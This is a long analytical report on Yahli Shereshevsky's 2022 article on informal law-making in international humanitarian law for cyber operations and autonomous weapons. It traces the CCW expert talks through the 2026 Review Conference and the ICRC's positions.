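# Yahli Shereshevsky's "International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies" (2022)

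## The article and the legal background

Yahli Shereshevsky, an international lawyer at the University of Haifa, wrote *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies* (2022) for the *International Review of the Red Cross*. It appeared online in June 2022 and then in a double issue on how international humanitarian law (IHL) develops. IHL, or the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who are not fighting. Shereshevsky argues that states are unlikely to agree on new treaties for technologies such as cyber operations and autonomous weapons, because some states have more of these technologies than others and so want different rules. He expects the law to change mainly through non-binding texts in which states, the Red Cross, expert groups and academics try to persuade one another of what existing law requires.

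Shereshevsky is a senior lecturer at the University of Haifa, where his staff page lists IHL, international law-making, and war and technology among his fields. He took his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and clerked at the Supreme Court of Israel. Before 2022 he had written about how governments and others shape the law of war without treaties, and about how that law applies to technologically enhanced soldiers, two interests that the 2022 article combines.

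### How the law of war is made

IHL governs conduct once a war has begun, while the Charter of the United Nations governs whether a state may go to war at all. According to the ICRC's factsheet *What is international humanitarian law?* (2022), IHL applies whether or not it was lawful to start the war.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian body that promotes international humanitarian law and helps develop it. It began as a committee that Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, established in 1863 after seeing the aftermath of the battle of Solferino. The ICRC helped bring about the main treaties on the law of war and publishes its own interpretations of them, but it cannot legislate. Cambridge University Press publishes the *International Review of the Red Cross* on the ICRC's behalf, so Shereshevsky's article appeared in the journal of one of the actors it studies.

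Most of the best-known rules are in treaties, which bind only the states that consent to them. In *The power of asking "how"*, his editorial to the double issue, Bruno Demeyere (2022) counts three waves of treaty-making since the Second World War. States concluded the four Geneva Conventions in 1949 and two Additional Protocols to them in 1977. They then negotiated narrower treaties, chiefly on particular weapons but also on subjects such as cultural property. Large numbers of states without the weapon in question have joined some of these weapons treaties, while the few states that have it have stayed out.

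The most important weapons treaty for the rest of this report is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. States add protocols to it on particular weapons, such as the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. They also hold the UN talks on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action.

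A state can have obligations under customary international law that no treaty contains. Customary law consists of unwritten rules drawn from what states do and accept as law. Both practice and acceptance are necessary. Acceptance, which lawyers call *opinio juris*, separates practice that the law requires from practice that a state follows as a matter of policy, as the ICRC's *Customary law* explains. For example, many armies might warn civilians before an attack because their commanders find it prudent. That practice alone would not prove a customary rule, but if their governments also declared that the law requires the warnings, this would be evidence of one. Government statements about the law therefore help to form it, and a government that stays silent leaves others to describe its obligations. Customary law also matters in war because it fills gaps that treaties leave, according to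 the ICRC's *Customary IHL*.

International humanitarian law also changes through interpretation. Treaty wording is often vague, and no court has general authority to fix its meaning for every state. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, judgments and the writings of scholars are only "subsidiary means" for determining what the law is. But anyone who persuades other lawyers to read a vague phrase in a certain way has, in practice, changed what it requires. For example, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has long disagreed with the United States and Israel about when a state may target members of armed groups. Under guidance the ICRC issued in 2009, a state may target someone as a member of such a group only if it can show that the person has a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in the fighting. The United States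 and Israel hold that membership is enough. Both sides are interpreting the same treaty wording, but they reach different conclusions about whom a soldier may lawfully kill.

A study or manual can describe a binding rule, and readers who accept the description will treat the rule as law, even though the document itself is not binding.

### What counts as informal law-making

Shereshevsky uses "informal law-making" broadly, to mean producing any non-binding text meant to shape international law. Three of his examples have little in common beyond fitting this definition.

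The ICRC published its two-volume Customary Law Study in 2005. It presents the study as a record of customary rules that already bind the parties to wars between states and to other armed conflicts, although no government adopted the study. Governments produced the Safe Schools Declaration, on protecting education in wartime, in a process led by Norway and Argentina. States that endorse it make a political commitment but take on no treaty obligation. The third example is the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, which runs to some 1,200 pages. Its drafters warn in the preface that their views are not necessarily those of the US government as a whole.

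The broad definition suits an inquiry into who succeeds in changing the law, since the people who write these texts all compete for the same readers. Its drawback is that nobody can tell from the shared label which texts will prevail. A judge has quite different reasons to consider a declaration that governments endorse and a survey by a humanitarian body.

Opinions differ on whether this development is healthy. Demeyere, the *Review*'s editor-in-chief, accepts that non-binding texts may be the best that states can manage at present, but thinks the trend has probably gone too far. Governments help draft these texts but can still deny that they agreed to anything, and the texts almost always say that they leave existing law unchanged. He worries less about a lack of rules than about too many rules of uncertain standing, which leave nobody able to say with authority where lawful conduct in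 war ends.

### The 2019 article on the United States and Israel

The 2022 article builds on an earlier one, *Back in the Game* (2019), in which Shereshevsky set out to explain a change in the behaviour of the US and Israeli governments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, both countries were fighting armed groups, in wars for which the treaties have few rules. Lawyers disagreed about whether such wars needed a new treaty, but nearly all thought states would never manage to conclude one. For most of the decade, the two governments disclosed their legal positions mainly when they had to, in court proceedings and in reports to UN committees, and some American documents reached the public only through leaks. Meanwhile the ICRC, international courts, human rights organisations and academics wrote a great deal, and most of them favoured tighter limits on force.

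In Shereshevsky's account, texts without binding force caused concern because readers with too little time may rely on them. He imagines a law clerk at the International Court of Justice who must find out whether a treaty article has also become customary law. She could collect the practice and legal statements of states herself, or she could open the ICRC study, the only substantial account of customary IHL. If she has no strong view of her own, the study is the efficient choice. He adds that the first standard people meet tends to anchor their later judgement, and that people tend to stay with whatever they take to be the status quo. He offers these as possible psychological mechanisms and does not test them on lawyers. His central point depends only on the more modest observation that people use the text that exists.

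If that is right, criticism alone will not stop lawyers from using an influential text. The Bush administration answered the ICRC study in 2007 with about twenty pages, mostly on the study's methodology, and lawyers kept using it. A government that wanted lawyers to consider a different rule had to write its own. The central argument of *Back in the Game* is that the United States and Israel began to issue unilateral, non-binding legal texts because the law could move away from their positions if they left law-making to non-state actors.

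The American evidence begins with speeches. John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the administration's detention policy at the London School of Economics in 2006. Shereshevsky treats that speech as an early exception and gives more weight to a 2010 speech by Harold Koh, the legal adviser under President Obama, to the American Society of International Law. Koh spoke on detention, targeted killing and drones, and other officials followed. The Defense Department published its Manual in 2015. In December 2016 the White House issued a 66-page report on the legal framework for American uses of force. The report cites the Manual several times without reservation, which gives the Manual some of the official standing that its own preface disclaims.

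Israel published a 164-page report on its 2009 war in Gaza, with about twenty pages on the law. After the 2014 war, it published another report with a fuller legal analysis. The Turkel Commission issued two reports in the years between. The government had set up the commission after Israeli soldiers boarded a ship bound for Gaza in 2010 and nine passengers died. Its second report, in 2013, dealt with how a state must investigate alleged violations of the law of war. This matters strategically because the International Criminal Court leaves a case to a state that is willing and able to investigate it properly.

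Shereshevsky also reads the form of these documents as evidence that the governments expected to have to persuade others. A government that only wanted to declare its position could do so in a few pages, but the first version of the American Manual has almost 7,000 footnotes. The Defense Department published it online, gave an email address for comments and revised the text twice in 2016. Israel issued its Gaza reports in English only, and in 2015 and 2017 it hosted large conferences for military lawyers and academics, with field trips. By contrast, one of the drafters of the 2004 British manual said that they had deliberately left out the most contentious questions of the day.

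Both governments almost certainly changed their behaviour, but their motive is harder to establish. The best evidence for Shereshevsky's explanation is in passages where they respond directly to non-state texts. Israel's 2009 report disputes that every rule in the ICRC study is customary, and its report on the 2014 war rejects the "continuous combat function" requirement. The timing also supports his explanation, since Israel prepared its reports on both Gaza wars while UN Human Rights Council inquiries were under way. The evidence is weaker for the United States. Shereshevsky concedes that domestic pressure for transparency may have played a part, and that commentators linked the date of the White House report to the coming Trump presidency. For Israel, he mentions two other possible factors, the greater intensity of the Gaza wars and a power struggle between the government and the Supreme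 Court. The evidence supports his claim to have found an important part of the explanation.

The article provides less support for conclusions about other countries than about the United States and Israel. Shereshevsky chose these two because critics of modern warfare discuss them more than any others, which gives them unusually strong reasons to respond. States that hold similar views but are discussed less can, as he says, free ride on what the Americans and Israelis write.

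The law on cyber operations was as vague as the law on armed groups, yet by 2019 neither government had written much about it. Shereshevsky attributed this to the Tallinn Manual, a set of rules that an international group of experts drew up under the auspices of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Lawyers sympathetic to military needs had a leading role in the project. The manual's contents suited the two governments well enough, and a text by independent experts looked more neutral than one issued by a ministry would have.

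From this contrast he derived five conditions under which a state can be expected to write its own account of the law:

- Non-state actors have produced texts on the issue, or will soon.
- The state has a significant interest in it.
- Those texts conflict with the state's position.
- No influential non-state text offers a competing account.
- A treaty or a joint declaration would cost too much to negotiate.

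The conditions are plausible, but Shereshevsky drew them from the same few cases that they explain, and the cyber example now looks weak. Governments soon began to state their positions, even though the expert manual was congenial to them. France set out its views on IHL and cyber operations in 2019, and Roy Schöndorf presented Israel's perspective in 2021; Shereshevsky cites discussions of both in the 2022 article. He had, however, acknowledged that questions outside IHL, such as sovereignty in cyberspace, might lead governments to speak.

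### The scope of the 2022 article

In 2022 Shereshevsky applied this account of law-making to four kinds of technology: cyber operations, military artificial intelligence (including autonomous weapons), drones, and the enhancement of soldiers' abilities. He sees two differences from the earlier disputes over armed groups. A government may not know which rule would serve its interests when a technology changes quickly and few armies have used it. Reliable information about new weapons is also hard to get. Both problems make it harder to write even a non-binding text.

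Shereshevsky describes a law-making process and says he takes no side on what the rules should be. The coverage is uneven, since many of the detailed examples come from cyber operations, where an expert manual and some national statements already existed. Autonomous weapons are one of several cases, and patterns from cyber law may not apply to them.

Shereshevsky discusses four themes. The first is how likely new treaties are. The second is the disagreements that recur from one technology to the next, such as how to balance military need against humanitarian protection and whether existing law is adequate for new technologies. The third is who takes part in making the law, from governments to individual scholars, and how they use treaty interpretation and custom to advance their views. The fourth is what he calls micro-processes, the choices of argument and form that drafters make to try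 to give an informal text authority and legitimacy.

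## Why he expects no comprehensive treaty, and the Geneva talks as a test

Shereshevsky expects that states will not conclude comprehensive treaties on new military technologies because, he argues, governments must want roughly the same rules before they will join a treaty. The few states that have most of the new technology want loose rules, since strict ones would take away an advantage, while states without it want strict rules because they are more likely to face the weapons than to use them.

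Suppose two neighbouring armies have similar artillery. Each expects to fire shells and to be shelled, so a limit on shelling would both restrict and protect each of them. If only one army has autonomous drones, a limit on drones would severely restrict that army and protect only the other. The government with the drones would need another reason to agree, such as public disgust at the weapon or a fear that its rival will soon catch up.

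Shereshevsky also draws on Sean Watts, an American law professor who compared weapons that states have agreed to restrict with those they have not. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), Watts identified six attributes that seem to affect whether a weapon is restricted: its effectiveness, its novelty, how far armies have deployed it, whether military medicine can cope with the wounds, how much it disrupts the existing order, and its notoriety. Effectiveness matters most here, because armies rarely give up a weapon that helps them win. Autonomous weapons look hard to regulate on this count, because a drone that can find its own target keeps working after the enemy jams its radio link, while a remotely piloted one may not.

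These two parts of the argument can have opposite effects on the chances of a treaty. If autonomous drones become cheap and most armies acquire them, states' interests should become more alike, which makes a treaty easier. But armies would be buying the drones because they work, which makes a treaty harder. The argument does not establish which effect would be stronger, so it is more convincing about the next few years than about the long run.

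### Weapons treaties that look like exceptions

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the best counterexample to Shereshevsky's forecast. States agreed to it before any army had used such lasers in war, and 111 of them had joined by May 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The United States, Russia and China are all parties. But the protocol bans only lasers meant to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers for range-finding and guidance, even if these sometimes damage eyesight. The major powers gave up little they wanted, as Watts's point about effectiveness would suggest.

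Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions are harder cases for his argument, because many armies did want them. Groups of willing states negotiated bans on the mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008, both outside the CCW. Shereshevsky replies that major military powers stayed out. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a more extreme case, since no state that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

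Supporters of such treaties answer that a ban can stigmatise a weapon even for governments that never sign. US practice partly supports this, since the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991. But it sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, so the stigma did not stop it from supplying these weapons when they were useful in a war.

Both treaties have since lost members. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the mine treaty's operation, although the treaty has no clause that allows this. All five states that left the mine treaty border Russia, which never joined it. About 160 states remain in the mine treaty, so the ban has not collapsed.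 Still, the withdrawals extend Shereshevsky's point, because they suggest that when a major power stays outside a weapons treaty, its neighbours may come to regret having joined.

### The expert group up to 2021

CCW parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016 (United Nations, *Final report*, 2025). Review conferences are larger CCW meetings, held about every five years. Despite its name, the GGE consists mostly of diplomats, and every party may attend.

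Shereshevsky thought the GGE was unlikely to produce binding rules. He saw it as useful mainly for developing soft principles, which are agreed statements without legal force, and for getting governments to put their positions in writing. Those positions can serve as evidence of customary law.

When Shereshevsky wrote, the GGE's main achievement was a list of eleven guiding principles from 2019. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for their use because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles would probably not have stopped any weapons programme, but governments do use them in argument. One principle describes the CCW as "an appropriate framework" for the subject. In a 2023 General Assembly debate, a delegation opposing a resolution on autonomous weapons went much further than that agreed wording, citing the principles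 as confirmation that the GGE was "the only and best forum", according to the UN meeting record.

The GGE then failed to agree on the report it had to prepare for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Its chairperson produced a summary of the discussions instead, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*. The conference did not open treaty negotiations and sent the GGE back for further talks, which took two weeks in 2022. Shereshevsky published his article six months after the conference, so the 2021 failure was part of his evidence. Only later events can test his forecast.

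### The Seventh Review Conference

The talks made progress after 2022. In 2023, CCW parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In diplomatic language, an instrument is a formal text, binding or not. The Dutch chair drafted the elements and revised them from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026, more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

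The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to the conference's preparatory committee. The report describes the weapons in question as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without operator intervention. It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. It also lists measures for complying with IHL, such as limiting the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation, and guarding against operators' tendency to trust a machine too much. The ICRC objected that the GGE had mostly restated general principles. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the ICRC's working paper, a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text.

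States therefore arrived in Geneva on 16 November 2026 having agreed on a text but not on what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a new protocol within a year, settling the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating the discussion first. The United States preferred a non-binding text. In a paper of 4 November, it argued that states could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. A third proposal, for a protocol by 2028, had majority support early in the week.

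| | Text | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Conference proposal | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Decision | Instrument of open legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the majority's proposal became the final decision. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so the account may favour that side, but it is specific about the sequence of drafts. On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. By Thursday evening, the operative parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative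 to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday, the pro-treaty majority made a series of concessions, and the planned protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

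The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s reporting. The GGE must now develop, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. Its 2028 report is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session under this mandate opens on 1 March 2027.

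The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass might look half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both have a point, because drafting an instrument is a step beyond listing its elements, but any party can still prevent the GGE from recommending a protocol in 2028.

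### How far the result supports his explanation

Shereshevsky's forecast has held up. More than four years after his article, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons and no mandate to negotiate one. He was also right about how the GGE would be useful. It has produced more principles and led governments, including the United States, to set out detailed positions in writing. The 2026 report repeats the 2019 statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

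The forecast was fairly safe, though, because the CCW has not restricted another type of weapon since the mid-1990s (a 2003 protocol deals with clearing up explosives after a war). Someone could have predicted failure every year since then and been right without any theory of why.

The failure also doesn't show that unequal technology was the cause. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the result would have been the same if Russia had objected because it dislikes UN treaty-making in general, or because its delegation lacked instructions from Moscow, as its head reportedly said. The conference's final document does not name the objectors or give their reasons.

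Votes in the UN General Assembly are more informative, because a majority decides and each state must show its position. On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's committee on disarmament called on CCW parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. 日本時事新聞 reports a vote of 163 to 5 with nine abstentions, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same number in favour. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

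The vote partly fits Shereshevsky's argument, since three of the five opponents have advanced military technology, and China, another leading developer, did not vote in favour. But Belarus and North Korea are not obvious technological leaders, and both are close allies of Russia. No NATO member except the United States voted against, although several others have large arms industries. However, the resolution only asked for negotiations on an instrument and committed nobody to the result, so some of the 163 states that supported it might still resist strict rules once drafting began.

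Changes over time are harder for the argument to explain. In 2023, the same committee passed a milder resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 to 5, and the United States voted for it. The stronger wording of the 2026 text may account for some of the American shift. But the United States already had its technological lead in 2023, and it changed presidents between the two votes.

Both leading objectors also resist agreements where new technology is not the issue. On the day of the 2026 vote, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, which 178 states supported. Russia forced the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024 into informal mode by demanding restrictions on observers. Laura Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) describes how states use the consensus rule to block progress on autonomous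 weapons and on incendiary weapons, which, like small arms, are old and widely held.

Japan's position suggests another motive for resisting a treaty. In 2024, its government said that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, yet it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones and wanted every state with advanced technology to take part. 日本時事新聞, which is sympathetic to this view, argues that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. A government that does not want the weapons can therefore still be wary of a treaty because it doubts that its rivals will join. This argument also concerns unequal positions, but Shereshevsky's is about states protecting their own advantage.

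Technological inequality between states probably explains some of the American and Russian resistance, but the evidence does not show how much. The consensus rule is enough to explain why that resistance prevailed.

### A treaty outside the CCW, and other objections

If the consensus rule is the obstacle, states could negotiate somewhere else. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies campaigns against weapons, argued for this after the 2021 failure, and Human Rights Watch has also argued for leaving the CCW. A group of willing states could hold its own conference, as states did for mines and cluster munitions, or the General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote. Løvold draws the same conclusion from the 2026 conference.

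There may well be enough votes for such a process. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch was also still calling for a treaty four days before the conference opened, when it published *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

Shereshevsky's reply about mines and cluster munitions applies here too. Willing states can write a treaty, but the states with the most advanced weapons can ignore it. This is persuasive if the treaty's purpose is to restrain the United States, Russia and China directly, but less so if it is to set a standard that other governments and the public can hold them to. On Shereshevsky's own account of law-making, such a treaty would still matter to states it does not bind, because their critics would quote it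 as evidence of what the law ought to be, or already is, much as lawyers quote the ICRC's study of customary law.

A treaty among a hundred willing states would therefore count against Shereshevsky's forecast that states will not make treaties on these technologies. But if the main military powers stayed away, the same treaty would support his explanation for the forecast. To avoid this conflict, "comprehensive" has to mean that those powers take part.

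*How international humanitarian law develops*, an article in the same double issue of the *Review*, argues that new binding rules are both necessary and possible. Shereshevsky could accept that they are necessary without changing his forecast, which is about what governments will agree to. His disagreement with the article is over whether such rules are possible. The blinding lasers protocol supports his critics on this point, because it shows that even the major powers will accept a ban when it is narrow enough. A protocol that banned only autonomous weapons with unpredictable behaviour might be a similar case, since commanders have little use for a weapon they cannot predict. But the GGE failed to agree even on that in September 2026, which is a bad sign for the prospects of such a protocol.

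*From treaty to custom* instead traces the turn away from treaties to the Additional Protocols of 1977, whose negotiation was so contentious that it damaged confidence in treaty-making as a way to develop the law of war. The United States has still not ratified either protocol. On this account, the turn began decades before cyber operations or autonomous weapons, so unequal access to these technologies cannot have started it.

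Shereshevsky's earlier work is compatible with this. The disputes he described in 2019, over wars against armed groups, also seemed impossible to settle by treaty, although they were not about a new weapon. States already had several reasons to avoid new treaties on the law of war before these technologies arrived, and unequal access to the technologies gave some states another reason.

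## Who shapes the law and by what techniques

Until states conclude a treaty on these technologies, older rules have to cover them, and someone has to work out what a rule from 1977 means for a wiped database or a drone that selects its own targets. Shereshevsky looks at who does this work and how they try to get others to accept their interpretations.

### The participants

Governments start with the greatest advantage, because their conduct and their statements about the law create customary law. They publish manuals, speeches and legal opinions, and negotiate joint texts at the UN. The main ones on cyber operations came from a UN group of governmental experts on state behaviour in cyberspace (the cyber GGE), which was separate from the group on autonomous weapons and much smaller. Its members agreed in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2017 they failed to produce a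 report, partly because some feared that spelling out how IHL applies to cyberspace would make cyber conflict look legitimate. In 2021 they accepted that IHL applies to cyber operations during an armed conflict, but left open most questions about how it applies.

A government has a stake in its own legal opinions, so when its defence ministry concludes that the army's methods are lawful, lawyers elsewhere may suspect that the ministry chose its conclusion before working out the reasoning.

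The ICRC has a reputation for neutrality and long experience of dealing with armies. It publishes studies, commentaries on the Geneva Conventions and position papers, and governments pay attention to them. When it set out its position on autonomous weapons in 2021, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, told Defense One (2021) that many states would probably "take their cues from the ICRC". But no state has to accept the ICRC's reading of the law, and although the ICRC is neutral between the parties to a war, governments that want more military freedom see it as favouring stricter rules.

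Expert groups shape the law by writing manuals. The best known on new technology is the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations, which followed similar manuals on naval warfare in 1994 and on air and missile warfare in 2009. The experts have no mandate from states. Their authority comes from their knowledge and their agreement with one another, and whoever picks the members can influence the result.

Individual academics have even less influence, but they can respond to a government's speech on a blog the next morning, while a manual takes years to write. Many academics also advise ministries or sit in the expert groups, so the same person may help write a text and later cite it.

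Shereshevsky says little about campaigning organisations. This gap matters more for autonomous weapons than for cyber operations, where governments, military lawyers and scholars did most of the writing. In 2013, the British organisation Article 36, which works on weapons, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" for the idea that people must keep sufficient control over a weapon's use of force. Governments still dispute the phrase, and many prefer to speak of human judgement. But they have spent more than a decade arguing over a question that a small organisation framed, and an account of informal law-making should explain how that happened.

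Shereshevsky's central contrast is between states' formal authority to make law and the apparent neutrality of non-state actors, who cannot make it. Because states look biased when they explain the law, each side has something the other needs, and those that want similar rules have good reason to work together.

Shereshevsky points out that this cooperation can serve looser rules, although people tend to picture humanitarian groups joining sympathetic governments to tighten them. A government that wants freedom of action can find military lawyers and scholars who share its views, give them a platform and later quote what they write. An example of cooperation for tighter rules is the 2023 joint appeal by the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

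### Existing law or new law

Drafters seek authority for a text through micro-processes, the first of which is choosing a type of argument. They can present a position as what the law already requires or openly ask for a new rule.

*Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017), the expanded second edition, is Shereshevsky's main example of an appeal to existing law. In the introduction, its general editor, Michael Schmitt, calls it "an objective restatement of the lex lata" (the law as it stands) and writes that the experts "assiduously avoided" statements of *lex ferenda* (the law as someone would like it to be). But he also concedes that states keep most of their cyber practice secret and rarely state their legal views in public, which makes it hard to identify customary law specific to cyber operations.

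The experts dealt with this by starting from general rules. For example, IHL forbids attacks on civilian objects, and the First Additional Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence". Suppose an army wipes a civilian tax office's records without damaging the computers. The experts had to decide whether that is an attack on an object. They defined a cyber attack as an operation that can be expected to cause injury or physical damage, and most of them thought that data is not an object. On that view, the operation would not normally be an attack, so the rules protecting civilian objects from attack would not forbid it. No treaty contains this answer. The experts reached it by interpreting existing law, but another group could have reached the opposite result by the same method.

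This type of argument is appealing because it does not depend on anyone's consent. If the reading is correct, it binds every state immediately. Drafters who ask for a new rule instead more or less admit that the conduct they object to may be lawful today, and they depend on states to change that.

Shereshevsky's example of an open request is the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, in which the ICRC "recommends that States adopt new legally binding rules". These rules would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the use of any autonomous weapon against people. They would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons and the duration, area and circumstances of their use. The ICRC had called for internationally agreed limits since 2015, but now wanted them to be legally binding.

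Even this example mixes the two types of argument, which are probably better seen as ends of a range. The ICRC gave the indiscriminate effects of unpredictable weapons as a reason to ban them, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, Article 36 welcomed the ICRC's position on the understanding that new rules would both clarify how existing ones apply and address ethical concerns.

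### Form and publicity

Drafters also choose how a text looks, who helps write it and where it appears. Shereshevsky lists extensive footnotes, wide participation by experts, free online access, journal publication, conferences and social media. These can make a legal argument look better researched or bring it to more readers without making it more correct.

The Tallinn project used most of these techniques. The first group of experts held eight three-day plenary meetings between 2010 and 2012. For the second edition, the organisers sent sections to more than 50 reviewers "from every continent", according to the legal website Just Security. Every expert had to agree before the group adopted a rule. This made the rules more authoritative but also broader, because broad wording was easier to agree on. Disagreements went into the commentary.

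The Dutch foreign ministry then invited governments to comment on the drafts in confidence. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations attended, and Schmitt reports that their comments led to many changes. He still insists that the text expresses only the experts' opinions, not those of NATO or any government. The arrangement suited both sides, because the experts could show they had listened to states, and the states could influence the text without having to defend it.

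Shereshevsky's example is a speech that Roy Schöndorf, then Israel's deputy attorney general for international law, gave in December 2020 on how international law applies to cyber operations. Schöndorf argued that lawyers cannot assume that a customary rule from land, sea or air warfare also applies in cyberspace. They must first check whether the practice behind the rule is close enough to the cyber activity, and whether states accepted the rule only for the original setting. He also said that an operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage, and that only tangible things count as objects.

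These arguments are all about existing law, and they leave armies more freedom. The ICRC, by contrast, holds that disabling a computer network during an armed conflict can be an attack even if it causes no physical damage.

Schöndorf gave the speech at a US Naval War College conference, not in the Israeli parliament or at the UN. The text appeared almost immediately on *EJIL: Talk!*, a blog many international lawyers read, and then in the college's law journal. Israel thus stated an official position where scholars publish, and other lawyers could answer it there and cite it like an article. This fits the change of approach that Shereshevsky had described in *Back in the Game*.

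The ICRC is similarly careful about how it publishes its positions. Its president presented the 2021 position in a speech to diplomats. The ICRC (2021) published the text in all six UN languages and republished it that November in the *International Review of the Red Cross*.

### The ICRC's 2025 paper

In October 2025 the ICRC published a much fuller legal analysis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. It came out three years after Shereshevsky's article, so applying his scheme to it extends his argument.

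Most of the paper interprets existing law. The ICRC starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target or the moment of the strike. IHL requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and nobody can do so after activation. The ICRC therefore argues that each attack starts when someone activates the weapon, so the commander must judge in advance every strike it might make while it is active. This is feasible only under tight limits on the area and period in which the weapon operates.

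Much depends on when an attack starts, and the ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. It supports its view by analogy with the CCW's rules on mines, several of which apply as soon as a soldier lays the mine.

The paper also asks for a treaty. The four recommendations below differ in how far they go beyond existing law.

| Recommendation | Argument from existing law | What a treaty would add |
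|---|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable weapons | Using one is like firing blind, which is already unlawful | Certainty, since states disagree about the limits |
| Ban weapons that target people | A sensor may not recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering | A complete ban in place of a judgement in each case |
| Allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks | Other objects can gain or lose military status quickly | Protection for some objects that armies may now attack |
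| Allow use only where no civilians are present | The user cannot reliably foresee the harm to civilians | An end to the allowance for proportionate civilian harm |

The ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons comes close to restating existing law, but its limit on targets is mostly new. If an army requisitions a civilian lorry to carry soldiers to the front, existing law lets its enemy attack the lorry during that use, but the ICRC's treaty would not let an autonomous weapon do so. The ICRC does not claim that existing law forbids weapons that target people in every case. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which they would not create a significant risk of violations, and it adds ethical objections that it leaves outside the paper's scope.

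The ICRC both interprets existing IHL as forbidding the worst weapons and calls for a new treaty. The weakness of this combination is that an opponent can ask why states need a treaty if the law already forbids these weapons, and the United States took roughly that line in November 2026. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what IHL requires and that a treaty would settle the matter. That is a reasonable answer, but in giving it the ICRC concedes that its own reading is contested. The advantage is that a military lawyer who has to review a new weapon next year can use the ICRC's interpretation even if states never agree on a treaty.

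The ICRC also says that two of its proposals, on people and on types of target, are "grounded in present practice", because armies now generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. It does not claim that this practice amounts to a customary rule, although its reasoning resembles the start of an argument from custom. Armies may limit themselves for reasons of reliability or cost rather than legal obligation.

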